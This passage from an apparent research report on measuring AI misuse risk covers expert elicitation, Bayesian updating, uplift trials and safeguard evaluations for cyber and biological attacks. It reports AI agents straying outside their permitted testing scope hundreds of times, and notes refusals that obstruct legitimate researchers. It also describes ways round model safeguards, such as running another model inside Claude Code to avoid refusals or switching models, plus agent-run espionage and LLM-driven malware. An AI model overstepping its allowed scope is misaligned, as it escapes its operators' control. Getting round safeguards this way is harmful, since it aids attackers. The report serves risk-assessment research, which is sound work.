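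Most copied networks, like RAND's practice systems, have nobody defending them. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of both sets of tests on the Equifax copy. The success rate is best read as an upper estimate for a company with good security staff, though it may be about right for a small firm whose network nobody monitors.

Adding human defenders would make the tests more realistic, but Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests cost much more and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which tests of attack alone leave out. Counting the alarms an agent would have triggered, as MITRE's approach allows, is a cheaper compromise. Irregular's tests include monitoring software that reacts to the attacker.

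An undefended network can also spoil later trials if nobody resets it. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by building on progress a different model had left on the same target. Evaluators should restore the network between runs, unless they want to study how attackers exploit systems that someone else has already broken into.

### Refreshing the basket

A set of tests drawn from past cases will always lag behind attackers. Google's 12,000 records came from a period when the attempts Google lists were mostly requests for advice or code. Later in 2025, GTG-1002 used an agent to carry out most of an espionage campaign. An evaluator who had tested only the kinds of request in the earlier records would have missed this important change.

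Updating the weights alone would not have helped much. The earlier example gave malware a weight of 0.40. Cutting that weight by 12%, to match the fall in capability development in Guru and colleagues' data, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 leaves the score at 28.5%. Evaluators should spend more effort on new scenarios and new scaffolding, particularly when a case appears that the existing tests could not have represented.

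Experts can sometimes anticipate attacks before anyone has observed them. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported LameHug, malware used by the Russian group APT28. It contained descriptions of its tasks in ordinary language and used an open-weight model to turn them into commands. According to Infosecurity Magazine, MITRE's engineers had already developed a nearly identical prototype. Before the report came out, one of them had worried that an audience would think the idea was science fiction. Test designers could allow for such cases by reserving a few tests for attacks that experts expect, as European bank testers do with "scenario-X".

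Changing the tests makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. Price statisticians deal with the same problem by pricing the old and new baskets of goods in the same month. Google did something similar when it ran Gemini 3 Pro on both sets of challenges, but the model scored zero on the new set, so the results don't provide a common scale. A new set should include some tests that the current model can pass, or give credit for each stage completed, so that evaluators can see progress before a model completes a whole attack.

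Evaluators also need to handle old tests carefully once models solve nearly all of them. Google retired several of its other cybersecurity evaluations because they added little to the main set. Retiring tests saves money, but the skills they measured have to stay in the overall score. Suppose a model scores 100%, 100%, 40% and 20% on four equally weighted skills, for an average of 65%. If the evaluator drops the two solved skills, the average falls to 30%, and the model appears less dangerous even though it has not changed.

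Evaluators should record the assumptions behind each version of the basket. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to state which skills, tools and resources an attack requires and how capable the attacker is. Evaluators can then check these assumptions against new cases. If a test assumes a skilled operator and investigators later find beginners carrying out the same attack with AI, evaluators should change the test to assume a less skilled attacker, even if the network and the techniques stay the same.

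## Using expert judgement where the record is thin

Some attacks are too rare to study statistically. According to Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), only two computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) have damaged data and cost the world at least $1 billion since 2009. Both appeared in 2017, before criminals had language models to help them. An evaluator therefore has no past cases that show how much AI would add to this danger, and has to ask experts on such attacks what they expect.

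### From a scenario to an estimate

The research organisation SaferAI has published a detailed procedure for modelling the risk of cyberattacks that misuse AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine scenarios in six steps.

1. They chose an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The attackers ranged from hobbyists to the most capable state units, and the list of attack types started from the seven in Google's basket.
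2. They listed the ATT&CK tactics that the attacker needed, and left out any whose failure would not stop the attack.
3. They estimated each part of the risk without AI, using crime data, past cases and an expert's review.
4. They picked a measure of AI ability. One was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and the other was BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.
5. They asked experts how each part of the risk would change if attackers had a model that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty.
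6. They multiplied the parts together:

expected harm a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of passing each step of the attack, given that the attacker passed the earlier steps. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of three steps 80% of the time, while the rest pass each step 20% of the time. The average attacker would pass any one step 50% of the time, and multiplying that across three steps gives a success rate of 0.5³, or 12.5%. The actual rate is 26%, because the attackers who reach the later steps are mostly skilled.

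SaferAI ran the fifth step as a Delphi study, in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers and reasons, and then answer again. For every question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. A computer then drew random values from one expert's ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this across the panel. The resulting spread of possible losses reflects the experts' uncertainty.

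The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help. Their nine results therefore can't show what share of cybercrime AI affects.

### How small errors multiply

The figures below are invented. They describe a four-step ransomware attack, and the experts slightly overestimate how much AI helps the attacker.

| | Without AI | With AI, experts' estimate | With AI, true value |
|---|---|---|---|
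| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Attempts per attacker a year | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Chance of then running malware unnoticed | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Successful attacks a year | 200 | 622 | 366 |
| Harm at $200,000 each | $40 million | $124 million | $73 million |

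No single estimate is more than 20% too high, yet the experts would attribute $84 million of extra harm to AI, about two and a half times the true figure of $33 million. Subtracting the baseline makes the error proportionally larger, because it removes much of the true total but leaves the overestimate unchanged.

Errors in expert estimates partly cancel when some are too high and others too low. SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms multiplies ten estimates. If each were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors were independent, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If all ten errors went in the same direction, it would be wrong by a factor of 58. So an evaluator should worry more about a belief shared by the whole panel than about one eccentric expert.

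Some critics would ask experts for the total directly instead of estimating each step. A commenter on SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that multiplying the parts leaves out effects that could change the answer completely. For example, if an attack becomes very profitable, many more people will try it, and victims who lose enough money will improve their defences. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked only for a total may each have a different attack in mind. It conceded that its models treat the factors as independent, and said it would like to use both methods and compare them.

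Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), built a model of worm attacks with only three parts for each class of attacker: whether the class could launch a worm, whether any of its members would want to, and how much damage would follow. They kept it simple because forecasting research tends to find that simple models do at least as well as complicated ones when data are sparse. They also asked their panel to estimate the total risk directly, so that they could spot a problem with the model if the two answers differed widely.

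### What panels have estimated

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, so the panel covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one real expert checked the answers.

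In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's increase in total risk was far larger than the simulated panel's, in places by more than a factor of ten. Threat intelligence can help estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts, so better records would improve the weakest part of the calculation.

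In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in autumn 2025 increased expected harm, but it appeared to reduce harm from ransomware against large firms and from espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder these attackers, but part of the drop came from how they expressed uncertainty. They often replaced a baseline range that had a long upper tail with a narrow, symmetrical one, which lowers the average even if the typical value stays the same. The espionage result is also hard to reconcile with GTG-1002's largely automated campaign, although nobody knows what the group would have achieved without Claude. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

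*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested panels of language models more widely. The panels' estimates correlated at 0.87 to 0.95 with known results on three cybersecurity benchmarks. This is encouraging for predicting test scores, but a panel could rank every task correctly and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how many criminals will use the model.

In the GovAI survey, Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an "elite exploit" within three months. They use the term for an exploit that spreads without any action by the user, gives the attacker extensive control and works on widely used software. Under this scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected losses rose two- to fivefold. Respondents were told to assume that anyone could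 download the model and that it had no safeguards, so the figures describe something close to a worst case. The first round had 21 respondents, only eight of them cybersecurity experts, and the second had 17, four of them experts.

For biology, the main study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

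| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

By these estimates, safeguards and screening would cancel most of the added risk. The table also shows that experts rated a high test score as slightly more dangerous than half of all non-experts being able to make a live virus, although making a virus is much closer to an actual attack. The two medians are close enough that chance could explain their order, but the experts clearly treated the test as a sign of much broader ability.

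### Checking forecasts against results

The best check on expert judgement so far comes from a laboratory trial in which novices attempted three tasks related to making a virus, some with AI and some with only the internet. Before the results were known, 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), predicted how many novices would complete all three. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

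| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Each of these medians implied that AI would help, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists knew the most about the work, yet their median was the furthest off. They may have forgotten how hard the work is to learn, though 17 virologists and one trial are too few to show that experts generally forecast worse than superforecasters. The actual rates correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. This result is enough to reject the median forecast of 27%, but it does not rule out a small benefit from AI.

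By contrast, experts have underestimated how fast models improve. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. In the worm survey, the median expert expected AI to provide the specified help with elite exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. By July 2026, after Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos, Halstead and Righetti thought both dates looked too late. They could not rule out that an unrestricted model as capable as Mythos would already be able to provide that help.

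Extrapolating from past results has not been much more reliable. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from less than threefold to almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

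These checks suggest that an evaluator should treat two kinds of forecast differently. Panels have underestimated how soon models would reach high test scores, and have assumed too readily that such scores would translate into help for a novice. Making all estimates more cautious, or all of them less cautious, would improve one kind of forecast and worsen the other.

Few forecasts about misuse itself have reached their deadline. One that has is a RAND Forecasting Initiative question, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which concerned critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 2026. It resolved as "did not happen". The final estimate from 67 forecasters was 4%, but by then hardly any time was left for an attack. With about five months to go, the group's estimate had been 15%, according to the Initiative's *Forecasted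 Questions*.

The absence of an attack on one question barely distinguishes a 4% forecast from a 15% forecast, because even the 15% forecast gives an 85% chance of no attack. It would take about 19 similar questions, all ending without an attack, to favour 4% over 15% by ten to one. The question also required credible reports that a state was responsible and that AI played a substantial part, so an attack would have counted as no attack if nobody noticed its use of AI.

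### The case for imagined attacks

A record of past cases cannot include a kind of catastrophe that has not happened yet. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a July 2026 study of an attack on the American power grid that would leave around 100 million people without electricity for roughly a week. The disruption would be four orders of magnitude greater than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused, so an evaluator who relied only on the record would not test for it.

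Nuclear engineers also had a thin record of accidents to work from. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study that estimated the chance of reactor accidents from combinations of smaller failures. Critics disputed its numbers, and the commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the large failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident that year began with minor events of this kind.

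One objection is that an attack may lack a precedent because it is extremely difficult or because nobody wants to carry it out. Four orders of magnitude could be a warning or a reason for doubt. Criminals also change their plans when defences improve, unlike the parts of a reactor. An evaluator can meet much of this objection by taking as many parts of the scenario as possible from real events. Halstead and Righetti looked at 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023. Low-skilled people released many of them before 2005, when computers were easier to infect, which is evidence that such people would do it again if AI made it easy. Experts then had to estimate only the part of the scenario that had no historical evidence.

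Attackers can also turn a new capability into harm very quickly. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. By the end of June, other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that each caused billion-dollar losses. If a freely downloadable AI model gave people similar exploits, an evaluator who waited for the first case of misuse could have only weeks to respond, and the developer could not recall the model.

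Some attackers never use the capability they have. The people behind Conficker, a 2008 worm, infected about ten million computers but never launched a significant attack with them, apparently because they feared prosecution. Evaluators therefore need to estimate willingness separately from capability, and past behaviour is usually the best source for that estimate.

The cost of waiting is clearest for the worst harms. Suppose an epidemic would cost $1 trillion and AI raises its yearly chance from 0.3% to 1.5%, as the median expert estimated. The expected cost of that increase is $12 billion a year. Even if the experts overstated the increase fivefold, the expected cost would be $2.4 billion a year, so a decision to fund expensive safeguards would still be sound despite the poor estimate.

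But this reasoning would justify restricting almost anything if it were applied to every frightening story. Safeguards also have drawbacks, including refusals that obstruct legitimate researchers. Evaluators who watch the record do not have to wait for deaths, because developers also see failed attempts and requests that their models refuse, but these signs give much less warning of quiet work on a pathogen than of a common fraud.

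### The case against them

Adding detail to a story about an attack can make it seem more probable because it is easier to picture, even though each detail makes that exact attack less likely. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi survey in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The surveys defined harm differently and the 24 risks overlap, but experts who rate risks one at a time may well imply a higher total risk than experts who are asked for a single total.

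The biological forecasts give a similar reason for caution, because people appear to have been more alarmed by a hypothetical test result than by the real one. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the risk for 2028 at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. After AI had passed that test, the institute surveyed Parry and colleagues' 77 forecasters, and their median for a similar outbreak in the same year was 0.3%. However, the second panel had different members, and some may have been counting on safeguards.

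Defenders of elicitation can answer that breaking an attack into steps counters the influence of vivid stories, because it makes experts say where the attack could fail. Four steps that each seem likely, at 60%, give the whole attack only a 13% chance of success. This works if the list includes every necessary step, since multiplying the estimates cannot make up for a missing one. But *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) objected that the theories of how AI would add to biological risk were themselves uncertain.

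Panel members also tend to share assumptions, so their agreement may show only that they have read the same things. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report, and gave everyone the same 16-page briefing. They left their own probabilities out of the briefing to avoid influencing the answers. SaferAI simulated all its experts with the same language model, and their estimates varied less than those of the human experts.

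Consulting different kinds of people helps because estimates can depend heavily on who makes them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces forecasts from a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030. After the debate, the median expert still put it at 1.22% and the median superforecaster at 0.25%. Publishing only an average would hide this difference.

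The most serious weakness is that most of these estimates are never checked against an outcome. Nobody can score a forecast of what would happen if AI reached a level it has not reached, or of an epidemic with a yearly chance of 0.3%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that their respondents had no scoring or feedback to keep them accurate.

Organisers of expert panels can add questions whose answers will later be known, so that some forecasts can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, and to $31 billion if it is rapid. These forecasts can be compared with the FBI's next annual figure, though that will include crimes that did not involve AI. Even a clear result may change few forecasters' minds. After seeing the outcome of the laboratory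 trial, 26 of Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. That may be reasonable, since novices' laboratory skills are only one part of the risk, but it means a single trial can do little to correct a panel's estimates.

### Updating experts' estimates with observed cases

An evaluator can start with experts' judgement and correct it against the record. Developers already accept part of this idea. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to update their threat models regularly as they learn how attackers use AI. An evaluator can use a simple statistical model to calculate how much each new year of evidence should change an estimate.

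Suppose experts expect two incidents a year of a certain kind, and the evaluator gives their opinion the same weight as one year of data. Two years then pass in which nobody sees an incident. The standard way to combine these facts treats the number of incidents each year as a Poisson count, which is what results when events occur independently at a steady rate. A gamma distribution describes the uncertainty about that rate. It has two parameters, α and β, which behave like α incidents in β years of imaginary data, so here α = 2 and β = 1. If investigators see k incidents in t years and detect each with probability d, the updated estimate is

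(α + k) / (β + d × t)

With perfect detection, the estimate falls to (2 + 0) / (1 + 2), or 0.67 incidents a year. If investigators detect only half of incidents, two years of observation provide as much information as one year with perfect detection, and the estimate falls only to 1 a year.

| Detection probability | Updated incidents a year | Chance of at least one incident next year |
|---|---|---|
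| 100% | 0.67 | 44% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 56% |
| 5% | 1.82 | 73% |

Before the two quiet years, the chance of at least one incident in the following year was 75%. If only 5% of incidents are detected, that chance is almost the same after them.

The weight given to the experts matters as much as detection does. If the evaluator had treated their opinion as worth five years of data (α = 10, β = 5), two years with no incidents and perfect detection would have lowered the estimate only from 2 to 1.43 incidents a year. The experts' uncertainty can guide the choice of weight, because β, the weight in years, equals their mean estimate divided by its variance. A weight of one year suits a panel that is 90% confident that the rate is between about 0.4 and 4.7 incidents a year. Since panels have been badly wrong before, an evaluator might reasonably give them less weight than their stated confidence implies.

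The model's other assumptions can also fail. For example, incidents may come in groups. Halstead and Righetti calculate a yearly chance of about 13% from the two big worms since 2009, but both worms used the same leaked exploits. Counting them as one event would halve the rate.

The rate may also change as models improve, in which case quiet years with old models are weak evidence about new ones. A rough remedy is to give older data less weight. Counting the earlier of the two quiet years as half a year raises the perfect-detection estimate from 0.67 to 0.8. If the detection probability could be anywhere between 20% and 80%, the evaluator should report a range, which is 0.77 to 1.43 when both years count in full.

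For the rarest catastrophes, this method barely corrects the experts' estimate. If experts put the yearly rate of an epidemic at 0.3% and the evaluator uses a gamma distribution with α = 1, two years without an epidemic only lower the estimate to 0.298%, even with perfect detection. The evaluator has to update estimates for earlier and more frequent parts of the scenario instead, such as how many people ask for help with a pathogen or how many novices complete a laboratory task.

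## Measuring uplift for the attackers who exist

Evaluators can measure how much AI helps with some parts of an attack, rather than asking experts to estimate it. In an uplift trial, they give a model to some people but not others and compare how well the two groups do. The result applies only to the people, tools and tasks in the trial, so evaluators who want to predict real misuse have to choose participants who resemble real attackers, and tools and tasks like theirs.

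### Absolute and relative uplift

If p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it, there are two ways to express the gain:

absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀

relative uplift = p₁ / p₀

These can rank the same groups in opposite orders. All the figures below are hypothetical.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 2% | 60% |
| Success with AI | 6% | 75% |
| Absolute uplift | 4 points | 15 points |
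| Relative uplift | 3 times | 1.25 times |
| Attempts a year | 10,000 | 100 |
| Extra successes a year | 400 | 15 |
| Harm per success | $20,000 | $1 million |
| Extra harm a year | $8 million | $15 million |

Novices have higher relative uplift, and experts have higher absolute uplift. Neither measure shows which group adds more harm, because that also depends on how often each group attacks and what it does when it succeeds. Here the experts add more. But if AI also led novices to make 20,000 attempts instead of 10,000, their successes would rise from 200 to 1,200 and their extra harm to $20 million. A trial cannot detect a change in the number of attempts, so the evaluator has to get that number from threat intelligence or, as SaferAI did, from expert estimates.

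Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose relative uplift, the ratio of the success rate with AI to the success rate without it, as the main measure. They prefer it because it is easy to explain and has no units, so people can compare it across very different tasks. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat that as a warning that the model has given people a new capability. They give five as an example of the smallest ratio a trial should be able to detect.

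Skilled attackers could never reach a threshold of five. A group that succeeds 60% of the time without AI cannot have a ratio above 1.67, even if it succeeds every time with AI. The ratio can also be infinite by chance. If novices succeed 2% of the time without AI, a control group of 20 will have no successes in about two trials out of three, and any success with AI would then make the ratio infinite. Evaluators should publish both measures, along with the two success rates used to calculate them.

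### Participants' skill

Several recent trials have compared how much AI helps people of different skill levels. In a RAND trial of chatbots by Aguirre and colleagues, AI raised completion of the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical users, although most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026) reports a similar pattern in reverse engineering, which involves working out what a program does without its source code. With AI, novices understood programs about twice as fast and matched the experts, who barely improved.

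A hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box had different results. Teams with AI agents had their largest advantage on medium-difficulty challenges, where they did 3.89 times as well as teams without them. Among the top 5% of teams, the advantage fell to 1.69 times. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the contest compared 120 teams using AI with 958 that did not, and that less-skilled teams had weaker results. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have been better to begin with.

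Task difficulty could explain much of the disagreement. A trial with only easy tasks will suggest that AI mostly helps novices, because experts would have completed those tasks anyway. If the tasks are all hard, the trial may miss novices' gains altogether, because novices gain little on tasks they fail even with help.

The observed attackers aren't all of one type either. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of the cybercrime underground, found that AI-assisted coding had spread widely in 2026 but that only people with existing skills used it effectively. Anthropic concluded in September that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Both findings could be right about the attackers they cover, because Anthropic published its most notable cases, and these run until August, five months after the other study appeared. Evaluators therefore need to test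 people at several skill levels. Students are a reasonable stand-in for some attackers, since two members of a Chinese espionage operation in Anthropic's report were undergraduates at a school of computing.

Recruiters should also ask about experience with AI. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 people through a 24-hour contest. Participants who knew little about security but a lot about AI got competitive scores, while those with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. A criminal who has used coding agents for months will probably get more from a new model than a volunteer who has just watched a training video.

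### The tools attackers already have

The control group needs the ordinary hacking tools that attackers already use. In *Beyond Automation*, both groups worked on machines running Kali, a version of Linux that comes with many of these tools.

The baseline for a new release should also include older models. Suppose novices succeed 2% of the time without AI, 5% with a model that anyone can download and 6% with the new one. AI as a whole gives them four percentage points of uplift, but releasing the new model adds only one.

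Keeping AI away from a control group has become difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI, and that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours and may share information with each other. If a fifth of the novices in the hypothetical control group secretly used AI, the group's success rate would be 2.8% instead of 2%. The trial would then find an absolute uplift of 3.2 percentage points instead of 4, and a relative uplift of 2.1-fold instead of 3-fold.

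Professionals create the opposite problem. *Beyond Automation* also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, and 95% had used AI for it in the past year. Someone who normally works with AI may do worse without it than if they had never relied on it, which would exaggerate the uplift.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition in which the model works alone. Without it, an evaluator can't tell whether people used the model well or merely passed on its answers.

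### The model and its safeguards

An evaluator can test the public version of a model or a version without safeguards. The version without safeguards shows how much the model could help an attacker who gets past them. The public version shows what a novice would ordinarily get, including the refusals that slowed down many of RAND's participants. *Beyond Automation* avoided most refusals by running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash inside Claude Code. Real attackers also switch models when one refuses, so a trial that gives people a single model may understate what they could do.

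AISI and several partners have developed a way to connect the two versions. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that developers lacked a way to decide how good safeguards must be for a given level of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) converts test results into expected harm in four steps.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would need the model to answer.
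2. Paid testers try to get answers from the model with its safeguards on. The developer records how long this takes and adds time for each account ban they would have received.
3. Experts estimate how many novices attempt the attack each year, how long they are willing to spend, how much damage a success does, and how the chance of success grows with time. They estimate this growth both without AI and with an unrestricted model.
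4. The developer takes the success curve for the unrestricted model and delays it by the time the testers spent evading safeguards.

Suppose an attacker can put Q requests a week to an unrestricted model, and that evading the safeguards for the first r requests takes E(r) extra weeks. The fourth step is then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but later, and some will give up first. For each version,

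expected harm = attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

where the average is taken over the different lengths of time that attackers will spend. The uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded model minus the expected harm with no AI.

In the hypothetical case below, 100 people a year attempt an attack. One in ten of those who finish the work succeeds, and each success causes $10 million of damage.

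| | Weeks of work | Attackers who persist | Successes a year | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 2% | 0.2 | $2 million |
| Unrestricted model | 8 | 30% | 3 | $30 million |
| Model with safeguards | 20 | 5% | 0.5 | $5 million |

The safeguards cut the uplift from $28 million to $3 million a year, even though a patient attacker can still get past them.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and accept that some of its assumptions are false. They hold the number of attempts fixed, which leaves out people who attack only because AI has made it easier. They also assume that attackers keep using the same AI model. If attackers give up on one developer's model and finish the work on another's, the first developer has reduced its own contribution to the harm, but the total harm may hardly change.

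The method suits slow attacks better than fast ones. In one simulation, a technique that defeated all the safeguards became public, and the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit. That would leave enough time for a developer that can respond within a month. But in one breach described in Anthropic's September report, criminals went from first access to bulk data theft in hours. Clymer and colleagues leave attacks this fast as an open problem.

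### Chat windows and teams of agents

Participants in RAND's 2025 study typed questions into chatbots, whereas most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September report used AI to carry out or coordinate attacks. Much of the scaffolding needed for this is now free to download in frameworks such as PentAGI.

Tang and colleagues' contest shows how much working through a chat window can limit people. While the competitors used a chat assistant, the researchers ran autonomous agents on the same 17 newly written challenges. The best of 12 combinations of agent and model scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32. Many competitors wrote poor prompts or left out necessary context, which the agents avoided by directing themselves. However, the best of 12 results overstates how well the agents generally did, and the study had no control group, so it cannot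 measure uplift.

People contributed more in *Beyond Automation*, where the target was a whole network. Participants reported the weaknesses they found, and experts scored each one by severity.

| | People without AI | People with an agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found weaknesses on internal machines | 15% | 65% | No |

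To test whether people add anything, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the joint result of the person and the agent by the better of their separate results. For the average score this gives 65.95 / 76, or 0.87, which makes it look as if the person lowered the score. For reaching internal machines it gives 65% / 15%, or 4.3. The agent ran alone only once, so its failure to get inside could be bad luck. But in the records of the joint runs, people intervened most often when extending an attack after a break-in, which also suggests that they mattered at this point. The best individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI, so a strong expert could still beat every pair.

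A novice with a chat window and a skilled team running agents need separate tests because different things limit them.

| | Novice with a chat window | Skilled team running agents |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Knowing what to ask and how to use the answer | Staff time |
| Baseline | Search engines and public hacking tools | The team's usual tools and methods |
| Scaffolding | None | Agents with hacking tools and memory between sessions |
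| Useful outcome | Completing an attack at all | Victims and cost per operator |

Suppose a team breaks into 60% of its targets with or without AI, but AI agents let it attack 50 targets a month instead of five. Its success rate stays the same, but its victims increase from three a month to 30. A trial that gives each participant one target would miss this increase.

In RAND's follow-up, Claude Code solved the challenges when given simple instructions, which suggests adding a third test of novices using an agent. Sperisen and colleagues note that installing and running Claude Code may still put off some non-technical users, so the test should include that step.

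### Time, money and motivation

RAND's participants and those in *Beyond Automation* had eight hours to work on the challenges, whereas the hacktivist in Anthropic's report used stolen keys to keep a campaign going for a month. Keeping volunteers for that long would be very expensive, but evaluators can record progress every hour and check whether participants were still advancing at the end. If they were, the final success rate probably underestimates how often a patient attacker would succeed.

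Limits on computing power raise the same problem. AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens when it tracks models' hacking skills. The cap keeps results comparable over time but, as AISI acknowledges, understates what the models can do. An attacker using stolen API keys has no reason to keep to such a limit, because someone else pays for the tokens.

Motivation is harder to imitate. Participants in *Beyond Automation* each received 1,000 yuan for completing the study, and Tang and colleagues paid $10. Neither payment depended on success, whereas a criminal's income does. In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues think the AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. A determined criminal may need less encouragement than a volunteer, in which case the trial would overstate the criminal's uplift. The same encouragement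 could lead someone who is merely curious about hacking to carry out a first attack.

### Choosing the outcome

Evaluators often measure speed because it's easy to record. Among RAND participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical users were 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures exclude everyone who failed. If AI enables slower people to finish, their times lower the AI group's average speed, and the comparison understates the benefit.

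Some effects of AI can hurt an attacker. In *Beyond Automation*, 15 of the 20 participants with an agent went outside the part of the network they had permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without one. The group with agents made 505 such attempts, and the group without made eight. Criminals don't have permission limits to follow, but needless scanning can alert defenders.

Vaccaro and colleagues note that, for ethical reasons, evaluators have to use safe substitutes for the most harmful tasks. They propose checking that results on a substitute predict results on similar tasks, and suggest that the substitute results should explain at least a quarter of the variation in the others. This threshold is low, since a substitute could meet it and still leave three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

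*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), by Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda of Cisco, criticised these measurements more broadly. It argued that testers were treating success at a hacking task as evidence of risk without asking whether attackers would adopt the method or how much harm it would do. Adoption depends on whether AI lowers costs, allows larger operations, requires little skill and helps attackers avoid detection. Harm depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

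Their main example was phishing. Models could already write convincing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, possibly because writing emails was never what limited attackers.

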